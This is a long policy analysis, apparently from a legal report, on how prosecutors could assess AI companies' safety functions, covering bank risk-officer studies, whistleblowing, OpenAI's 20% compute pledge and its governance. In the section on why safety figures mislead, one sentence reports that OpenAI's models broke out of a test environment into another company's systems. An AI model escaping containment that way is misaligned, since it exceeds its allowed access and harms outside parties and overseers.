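Researchers have to compare many companies, including ones that stayed out of trouble, to find out whether a strong, independent control function is associated with less harm. Most available studies are of banks. They mainly look at risk management rather than compliance, and measure financial losses rather than crimes.

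A bank's chief risk officer watches for loans and trades that could lose the bank a lot of money. The job differs from compliance work but involves a similar conflict, because the risk officer has to restrain colleagues who often earn more when the bank takes more risk.

### Rank, pay and the size of losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk function at 72 listed US bank holding companies each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. Prosecutors ask about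 much the same things under the ECCP when they judge a compliance function's seniority and its access to the board.

The main measure of harm was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's stock over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the average bank. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between a typical bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with tail risk 5.4% lower the following year. For the average bank, that would mean a loss of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2%, which would mean a loss of about 4.1%.

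During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored well beforehand had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

The main problem with this evidence is that a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer isn't the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this concern in their own data. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade than other banks, and did not strengthen them faster. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed.

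Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed attitude to risk, and the link remained in that comparison. It doesn't remove the effect of an attitude that changes, for example when a bad year leads a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this partly by using changes in the scores of similar banks to predict each bank's own score, and concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result. But the method works only if similar banks affect a bank's risk solely through its risk function, which is doubtful, since similar banks often become cautious together.

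The bias can also make a strong risk function look less effective than it is in an unadjusted comparison. Banks with large derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, presumably because they needed them. So did banks whose chief executives stood to gain more from a volatile stock price. In Ellul and Yerramilli's unadjusted results, the correlation between the score and tail risk was not statistically significant, but banks with above-median scores did have significantly lower tail risk than the rest. The link was more consistent after they adjusted for each bank's size and business.

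### Whom the risk chief reports to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whom the chief risk officer reported to at 85 mostly large US banks in 2006. The officer reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The average bank in the sample lost 26% of its stock market value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, the paper found that returns were 24 to 33 percentage points higher at the seven banks, and 28 to 37 points lower at the six, than at banks with neither arrangement.

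This is the closest thing to a test of the reporting line that the Sentencing Guidelines reward, but the gap is probably too large to take at face value. The result depends on thirteen banks, and one of the main regressions fits sixteen explanatory variables to 85 observations. The comparison group is also odd because, according to Aebi and colleagues, most banks at the time had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually answered to the finance chief. If access to the top protects a bank, those banks should have done worse than the six whose risk chief answered to the chief executive. They did much better, so the six may have had some other problem in common. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out statistically.

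They also found that having a board risk committee was associated with lower returns, while each additional meeting was associated with higher returns. In one regression the two effects cancel out at six to seven meetings a year, and the average committee met about four times. Only about twenty banks had such a committee, so this estimate is very rough. Still, the finding suggests that a prosecutor would learn more from reading a committee's minutes than from knowing that it exists.

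The board's actions on risk may matter too. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found significantly better performance at banks that adopted "risk appetite" practices, under which the board decides how much risk the bank will accept. The thresholds in an AI company's safety framework serve a similar purpose.

### What happened when Congress required it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 helped researchers separate the effect of strong risk functions from the caution of the banks that choose them. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel et al., 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. If the required functions worked,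 risk should have fallen more at the banks forced to change. The paper also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it that had no risk committee.

They found no effect. The same team later ran 120 versions of the test with five measures of risk, and summarized the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, about what chance alone would produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant difference.

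This is better evidence about cause than the earlier studies offer, but it answers a narrower question. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could check whether a committee met every quarter and had an independent chair, but not whether its members understood risk or whether the risk chief really reported to it. The banks that had to change had not created these posts on their own, so they may have done the minimum. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to run the threshold test for risk chiefs. Overall bank risk fell after the law passed, and the researchers accept that the law's other provisions may have hidden any effect of the new posts.

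Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because they tested whether a risk function existed, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong it was. On that reading, the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to comply may have had something like a paper program. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who looked at financial institutions that set up risk committees voluntarily and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

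Some researchers think control officers can increase risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) linked the appointment of chief risk officers to banks' growing use of new and complex derivatives. They suggest that the risk experts wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk and saw derivatives as a good way to do it. They also suggest "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take chances after doing something responsible.

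Similarly, *To control or to compromise* reports that companies with higher-ranking compliance chiefs were more likely to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials. The paper infers that promotion makes compliance chiefs more accommodating. But companies that do a lot of business in corrupt countries also have more reason to give the job a high rank, just as banks with big derivatives desks had stronger risk functions.

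### Why many warnings can be a good sign

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch gave early results from their study of internal reporting systems at more than 900 public companies. Employees use these systems to report matters such as harassment, theft, safety problems and suspect accounting. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. Companies whose systems were used more did not have more employees complaining to regulators.

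Stubben and Welch published the final version of their study in 2020. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) says the study found fewer government fines and lawsuits, but calls the overall record of whistleblowing systems "decidedly mixed".

More complaints can go with fewer lawsuits because the number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how many of them employees are willing to report. Suppose employees at one company report 10 of its 100 problems, while employees at another report 20 of its 40. The second company has twice as many reports but fewer than half as many problems, and its managers hear about 20 problems early enough to act, compared with 10 at the first. HSBC's compliance staff, who eventually stopped asking for more people, were like the first company's employees.

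Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if worse problems were driving both. Good management could still explain the result, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily were more profitable, and among large companies, those with weaker governance used them less.

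Accusations that reach the government may deter misconduct too. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) found that companies facing whistleblower allegations misreported their finances less than comparison companies did for at least two years afterwards. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, if employees tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst.

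A prosecutor who finds fifty written concerns in a safety team's files should examine what managers did about them, rather than assume that the company is worse than a rival with none.

### Turnover

The ECCP also has prosecutors ask about turnover among compliance and control staff, but there is very little evidence on how to interpret the answer. Research linking the departure of compliance chiefs to later misconduct is hard to find.

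*Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times*, by the executive recruiting firm Russell Reynolds Associates, reports that 35% of companies in its 2015 count had hired a new compliance chief in the previous three years. Almost five years later the figure was 39%. That is roughly one company in eight each year, though some of the hires may have filled newly created posts. A single change of compliance chief is therefore quite ordinary. The count doesn't cover the staff below the chief, and most departures from AI safety teams are at that level.

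Departures can also result from misconduct. In *Bank Misconduct, Board Diversity and CEO Turnover*, Casu, Gallo and colleagues (2022) studied EU banks that US regulators fined between 2009 and 2018. Boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after a fine, though not while the investigation was under way. If the same is true of compliance staff, high turnover at a company with a record of misconduct may mean that it was correcting the problem. Ellul and Yerramilli found no relationship between a change of chief executive and a bank's tail risk the next year.

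The New York City Bar Association (2023) warned that fear of personal liability for other people's misconduct can also drive compliance officers out of their roles. An officer who leaves for that reason may have seen something wrong, or may only have read about regulators pursuing a compliance officer elsewhere.

A useful study would count the departures that occurred before anyone outside the company knew of the misconduct, and compare them with departures at similar companies without misconduct. It would also need to distinguish between people who resigned and people whom managers pushed out. Until someone does such a study, a prosecutor has no statistical basis for treating any particular rate of turnover as a warning sign.

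### From banks to AI companies

AI companies face a conflict of interest fairly similar to the one at banks. Traders and bank executives gain from risks that usually pay off, and outsiders find it hard to tell skill from luck until something goes wrong. Executives at a frontier AI company may likewise gain from releasing a model early, and outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly the company tested it. Prosecutors therefore have some reason to look at the head of safety's rank, pay and board access, and to give little weight to the job title alone.

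The effect sizes don't carry over to AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli measured bank shareholders' losses on bad days, whereas an AI company's investors might profit from a release that harms other people. Banks also lose money often enough for researchers to count the losses, while some of the harms that safety teams work on have never happened. And five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are far too few for this kind of statistical analysis.

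The bank studies measured rank, pay, meetings and reporting lines, but not the risk function's budget or headcount. So they don't show whether TD Bank would have behaved better with a bigger compliance budget, and they are even less useful for judging how much compute an AI safety team needs.

Dobbin and Pernell's argument may apply to AI. If a respected safety team makes executives feel that a release is under control, they may release more powerful models sooner than they would have without the team. A large safety budget would then be weak evidence of caution. The bank data can't show whether this has happened at any of the five companies.

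A defence lawyer could cite the Dodd-Frank study to argue that a missing safety officer or board committee made no difference. A prosecutor could reply that the study tested whether those posts existed and could not measure how much power the people in them had. Neither argument would show what happened at a particular company. It would probably be more useful to follow that company over time, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with each bank, and see whether it cut back its testing after the head of safety lost direct access to the board. The company could still answer that a new competitor had led it both to cut testing and to remove that access.

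## What companies promised and spent on safety

Nobody knows how big an AI safety team's budget should be, so outsiders find it hard to call one too small. But if a company publicly promised a specific amount, a prosecutor can compare that amount with what the company provided. OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023, and no other frontier AI company seems to have made a similar one.

### The superalignment pledge

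On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledges computing power to a new team twice, in different words. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeats the 20% of compute "secured to date", adds "over the next four years", and gives the purpose as aligning superintelligence. In the same passage, OpenAI calls the team its chief bet on basic research but says it expects many teams to contribute. The announcement doesn't state how much compute OpenAI had secured or how much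 the team would get in any given year.

Most people repeated the pledge without the words "to date", which limit it a great deal. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). A South China Morning Post headline said the work would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Quartz later described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing power over four years.

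In May 2024, just after both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it, *Fortune* reported that the company had never kept its promise to give the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). About six anonymous people who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. The team got its chips from OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused.

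Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered *Fortune*'s questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

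Five US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2024. They asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to put 20% of its computing resources into AI safety research, what steps it was taking to do so, and, if not, what percentage it was using. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it "had secured" to AI safety over several years. It said this commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team, and that OpenAI was still upholding the pledge. Its answer about the pledge gave no figure for the compute it had used.

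The announcement supports part of that reply. OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute, so it never clearly promised the whole 20% to Superalignment. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than "AI safety". It also described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI counts those efforts toward the 20%, it is counting work that it had distinguished from the new project.

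In April 2026, *The New Yorker* published the first estimate of how much compute the team actually received. Mowshowitz quotes the relevant passages in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post very critical of the company. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

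Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reported.

Some of *The New Yorker*'s four sources may also have been among *Fortune*'s six, so the two reports aren't necessarily independent. People who worked on a disappointed team also have reason to judge its treatment harshly. Still, the accounts agree, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that contradict them.

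### How much 20% could be

A hypothetical example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to do 100 units of computing a year, and that its total capacity then doubled every year.

On the narrowest reading, OpenAI owed a fifth of one year's computing, or 20 units if a year's computing on its July 2023 chips counts as 100. It could give safety research 20% of its compute in the first year and nothing afterwards, or 5 units a year for four years. On a broader reading, it owed a fifth of the July 2023 chips for all four years, or 80 units. The senators and headline writers seem to have had in mind a fifth of everything, including chips that OpenAI acquired later, which would be 300 units.

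| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, for four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| *All the company's compute* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | *1,500* | |

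The broadest reading of the promise requires fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest. In the fourth year, a company following the narrowest reading would give safety research 0.6% of its compute and still keep its promise.

The words "to date" rule out the broadest reading, but it is harder to choose between the other two. Companies usually secure compute by buying chips or renting them for years at a time, so a fifth of the existing chips for four years is probably the more natural meaning. If "compute" instead means a fixed quantity of computing, the four years are only a deadline for using it up. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

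*The New Yorker*'s figure is a share of the company's compute, presumably at the time, so it can't be compared directly with a promise based on its compute in July 2023. In the example, 1–2% of the first year's compute is one or two units, while the slowest even schedule would have given the team five. Even if OpenAI's capacity had doubled, the team would have had at most four. So if the estimate is right and capacity grew roughly that fast, the team got less than an even schedule required on any of the three readings. OpenAI could reply that other teams also did work that counted, or that it planned to deliver most of the compute later.

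OpenAI can also say that nobody can yet call the pledge broken, because the four years end in July 2027. Waiting greatly reduces the share of a year's compute needed to keep it. In the example, OpenAI could give safety research no compute for three years and then meet the 20-unit version with 2.5% of its fourth-year compute, or the 80-unit version with 10%.

*The New Yorker* valued the compute OpenAI pledged at potentially more than $1 billion. According to a letter from Senator Warren, OpenAI has since committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. A billion dollars is less than 0.1% of that. OpenAI may well be able to show in 2027 that it met the literal terms of its promise, but that would do little for researchers who needed the chips in 2023.

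### What the companies disclose

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must report its research and development costs and number of employees, but no rule requires it to give separate figures for safety. The share-offering documents of 2026 are therefore better evidence of how much the companies could afford to spend than of how much their safety teams received.

OpenAI has filed a confidential draft for its IPO, and Parekh (2026) reports that the offering is now expected next year. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO*, the company projects that by 2028 it will be spending roughly $122 billion on computing power for all its research. Devoting a fifth of that to safety would cost about $24 billion, which gives some idea of how expensive the broadest reading of the pledge would have become.

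The best public figure for the size of an OpenAI safety team also comes from outside the company. Kahn reported that Superalignment had about 25 people when it ended. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees the previous November and was growing quickly, so the team was perhaps 2% or 3% of the staff. If *The New Yorker*'s sources are right, its share of compute was slightly smaller than its share of staff. But many OpenAI employees worked in sales, law or other jobs that use almost no research compute, so one would expect a research team to have a much larger share of compute than of staff.

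On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) links the company's legal form to its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The law does not set a minimum amount that such a company must spend on its purpose.

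*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably using a wider definition, and its money on hand at $131 billion. With that much money, Anthropic would find it hard to argue that it couldn't afford more evaluators. It could still argue that it was short of chips, since Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has contracted for.

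Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is a commentator's view of how Anthropic presented itself to investors, and it isn't evidence of what the company spent.

Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group working on risks from very advanced AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The group had therefore nearly doubled, but the growth rates alone don't show whether it went from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190. The researchers gave no budget, and the research spending that Alphabet publishes is for the whole company, including much work outside AI.

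In September 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, said that it had 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $13 billion on them since 2016. Most of that work concerned harmful posts, fake accounts and election interference on its social networks, so a prosecutor could not use these figures to show what resources Meta put into testing AI models. No comparable figure for Meta's AI model safety staff appears to be public.

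xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which filed its prospectus publicly on May 20, 2026, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), and listed its shares in June. Prosecutors interested in xAI would therefore have to separate its safety work from the accounts of a rocket company as well as from the rest of its AI business.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, publish safety frameworks and assign "sufficient resources" to this work, but gave no number. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that a company broke the promise about resources, because the company can always say that it thought its resources were sufficient.

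### Why the figures mislead

Much safety work also improves the product, so the size of a safety budget depends on which work is counted as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely, is a standard way of aligning models. It also helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. A company can reasonably count the compute for it as spending on either safety or product development.

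This problem is growing as AI systems do more of the research. Superalignment planned to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is working toward an automated AI researcher, which "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Suppose a company uses 2% of its compute only for safety and another 18% on automated researchers that work on both safety and more powerful models. The company can claim that it uses 20% for safety and a critic can say 2%, both based on real figures, depending on whether they count the automated researchers.

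The same percentage can also describe different things. In August 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, OpenAI introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add only 2% to the total. This figure is also unrelated to the 20% of 2023, which was for research.

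Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Such a delay could cost far more than a safety team's annual budget, but it would not appear in that budget. A company could fairly cite the delay to prosecutors as spending on safety, although they would also want to know what had gone wrong beforehand.

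A safety budget can grow while its share of total spending falls. If a company raises safety spending from $10 million to $30 million while its total spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion, the safety budget triples but its share drops from 10% to 3%. The company will cite the larger budget, while its critics will cite the smaller share. Prosecutors in the TD Bank case similarly compared the bank's compliance spending with its profits.

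The falling share doesn't necessarily indicate neglect. Monitoring has to keep up with the number of customers, while testing for dangerous capabilities depends more on how many models a company releases and what they can do. A model that cost ten times as much to train doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much to test, but a model that can break into computers when its predecessor couldn't may need new kinds of testing. Nobody has a good rule for how spending on alignment research should grow.

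Outsiders who can't see a company's safety budget sometimes count its published safety papers instead. These counts favor companies that publish freely, and they miss evaluation and monitoring, which produce few papers even when done well. A company may also keep a finding secret because publishing it would help attackers. A sudden drop in papers gives a prosecutor reason to investigate what happened to the team, but isn't enough to establish it.

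Whether a safety team had enough resources for a specific task is more useful to know than its share of the budget. If the company's own safety framework required ten tests before a release and the team had the staff and compute for only six, the team clearly had too few resources.

### What a broken pledge could prove

A pledge is evidence of what a company knew. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, that nobody had a solution for controlling it, and that it would commit a fifth of its compute to finding one. So it could hardly claim later that it had never considered whether the problem needed resources. But the announcement was about future systems much smarter than people, so it wouldn't show that executives knew of a defect in a product OpenAI was selling in 2024.

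The pledge itself could also be a false statement. Under the federal fraud statutes, prosecutors would have to prove that the company deliberately deceived someone about something important in order to get money or property. In *Durland v. United States* (1896), the Supreme Court held that a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never intends to keep it.

In 2016 a federal appeals court held that a deliberate breach of contract isn't fraud unless the company already intended to break the promise when it made it. The government had argued that Countrywide, a mortgage lender that Bank of America had bought, knowingly sold bad loans after promising good ones. The court threw out a penalty of more than $1.2 billion against Bank of America and others.

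Murati reportedly said the commitment had never been realistic. If the executives who approved the announcement believed this in July 2023, prosecutors would have the beginnings of a case. But the remark would show only that OpenAI had been too optimistic if Murati came to that view months later, after demand for ChatGPT had used up the chips. Prosecutors would want the drafts of the announcement, the chip forecasts from that summer and, above all, the first quarterly compute budget after the announcement.

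Prosecutors would also want to settle a disagreement among Kahn's sources. Five said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman and lost influence. Another said the team had trouble from the start. A shortage from the first month would suggest that OpenAI never planned to deliver the compute, while one that began or worsened after November would be consistent with a change in the company's priorities or the team's loss of the one leader able to argue for it.

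Even with proof of intent, prosecutors would need a victim who gave up money or property. Investors gave OpenAI money, but those who wanted profits may have been happy for it to use its chips for products. It is more plausible that employees were misled. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some researchers stayed because of it. But prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an employee's decision to stay gave OpenAI money or property in the sense the statutes require.

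OpenAI's reply to the senators may be more open to prosecution than the original pledge, because it described what the company was doing at the time. But OpenAI could point to the pledge's open-ended schedule to defend its statement that it was upholding the commitment. The federal law against false statements also covers only some statements to Congress, mainly those in administrative matters and in investigations under the authority of a committee or similar body. The senators wrote in their own names and mentioned no committee, so the law may not apply.

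OpenAI's most likely defence is that the pledge was an aspiration. Courts often dismiss claims over general statements, such as that a company is "committed to safety", because no reasonable person would rely on them. This defence fits the four-year goal, which OpenAI called "incredibly ambitious" while warning that it might fail. It is weaker for the 20% of compute, because OpenAI controlled that allocation, attached no such warning to it, and wrote that it was already "dedicating" the compute.

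Civil law has become stricter since 2023. California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially misleading statements about their safety frameworks or how they manage catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could therefore cover a new pledge like OpenAI's even if the company left it out of its framework. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue over deceptive statements to consumers, and has long done so when companies broke their privacy promises.

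A company takes on more legal risk by repeating a pledge in a share-offering document than by posting it on a blog. Investors can sue over a material misstatement in the offering document without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and making one willfully is a crime. This may be one reason for the cautious tone Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's filing.

Prosecutors might find the pledge most useful in a case that isn't about the pledge itself. If OpenAI had misled a customer about a safety test, for example, the refused requests for chips would be relevant to the ECCP's question of whether the company denied its control staff resources and why. The pledge would make it harder for executives to say that the requests were unreasonable, but only if the compute was for work connected with that test, and most of Superalignment's research was not connected with such testing.

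### Whether punishment would discourage promises

OpenAI is open to criticism over the 20% largely because it named a figure. Companies that promised nothing, or only "sufficient resources", are much harder to criticize. If prosecutors treated a missed target as evidence of a crime, lawyers would tell every AI company to avoid targets, and the public would lose one of its few ways to judge them. Similarly, some companies keep quiet about their climate targets, often to avoid accusations of deception, a practice consultants call "greenhushing".

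Fraud law already addresses much of this concern, since a company that makes a promise sincerely and later fails to keep it hasn't committed fraud. A company can protect itself further by saying what it will measure, reporting its progress, and announcing changes to its plans. OpenAI could have told the senators in 2024 that it had overestimated how many chips it could spare, and given them the current percentage they had asked for. That would have been embarrassing but much safer than leaving them with a misunderstanding.

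Promises that a company never means to keep are also worth discouraging. They help it hire and keep researchers who worry about safety, and they may persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary. They also mean that a rival that does devote a fifth of its chips to safety gets no more credit than a company that only promises to.

Cases are harder when executives half believe their promises. A chief executive may approve an ambitious figure, hoping the company will find the chips, while the people who manage the chips doubt it will. If prosecutors pursue such cases aggressively, companies will probably make fewer and vaguer promises. Legislators could avoid relying on pledges by requiring every large developer to report its safety staff and compute each year under common definitions. They would first have to decide how to count an automated researcher that works on both safety and capabilities.

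## Who safety teams report to and what they can stop

A safety team can have plenty of staff and chips and still be overruled on every release, so prosecutors also ask whom control staff report to and what happens when they object. Frontier AI companies give their formal answers in published safety frameworks, and OpenAI also gives them in undertakings to two state attorneys general. Formal powers are only a starting point, because someone can have the right to stop a launch and never use it.

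### OpenAI, from the evaluator to the chief executive

Suppose a week before a launch, an OpenAI evaluator finds that the new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of company leaders from several departments. The SAG decides whether the model has reached "High" capability. If it has, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and staff describe those safeguards in a second report. The SAG can then recommend the release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

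The SAG cannot stop the launch. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same executive appoints the SAG's members and chair for one-year terms and is responsible for resourcing the work. The executive can also decide without the SAG, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

The filibuster rule has a reasonable purpose, since a committee could otherwise delay a product for months by repeatedly asking for more tests. The annual appointments are harder to defend, because no one has to give a reason for dropping a member who has opposed several launches.

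The SAG's position is somewhat like that of the HSBC committee that advised on suspicious accounts and was repeatedly overruled by executives. Its recommendations could still matter a great deal in an investigation. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If the chief executive rejected a recommendation and the predicted harm followed, prosecutors would have a dated record of the warning and possibly many witnesses who had read the summary.

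Under this framework, however, most of the crimes a prosecutor could plausibly charge would never reach the SAG. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A false claim to a customer about a model's accuracy is far below that level, and OpenAI handles smaller risks through other processes.

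In May 2026, OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice. Under this framework, the company records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG and outside experts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new rules a watered-down version of the older framework. It points out that they omit the SAG's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

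OpenAI describes the two frameworks as complementary and says the older one may go beyond what the law requires. But SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which for OpenAI is the newer one. If executives bypassed the SAG, California might find it easier to show that OpenAI had misled the public about its procedures than that it had broken the newer framework.

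OpenAI staff have more power to stop work during training and testing than before a release, when someone has to persuade the chief executive to stop. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement who decides if the research team wants to continue and the safety team doesn't.

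### The board's safety committee

The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decisions. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and first gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors leading it, according to CIO Dive. The company's heads of preparedness, alignment science and security also served on it, so the committee included several of the people whose work it was reviewing.

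OpenAI then made the SSC an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* also named Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. None of these three was an OpenAI employee.

OpenAI's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Hearing from the evaluators would be more useful, because the leaders may themselves be responsible for a problem, as they were at TD Bank. The committee can demand reports from the leaders, and any employee can raise a concern under an internal policy. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't expressly authorize the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to speak to directors personally. The Sentencing Guidelines require that authority for compliance credit when senior managers were involved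 in the crime.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled. In October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

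In return, OpenAI made safety commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

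The committee's approval right may be stronger than the power to halt a release. If releases need its approval, the company has to wait for an answer, whereas a committee that can only halt releases has to notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders don't know which actions need approval.

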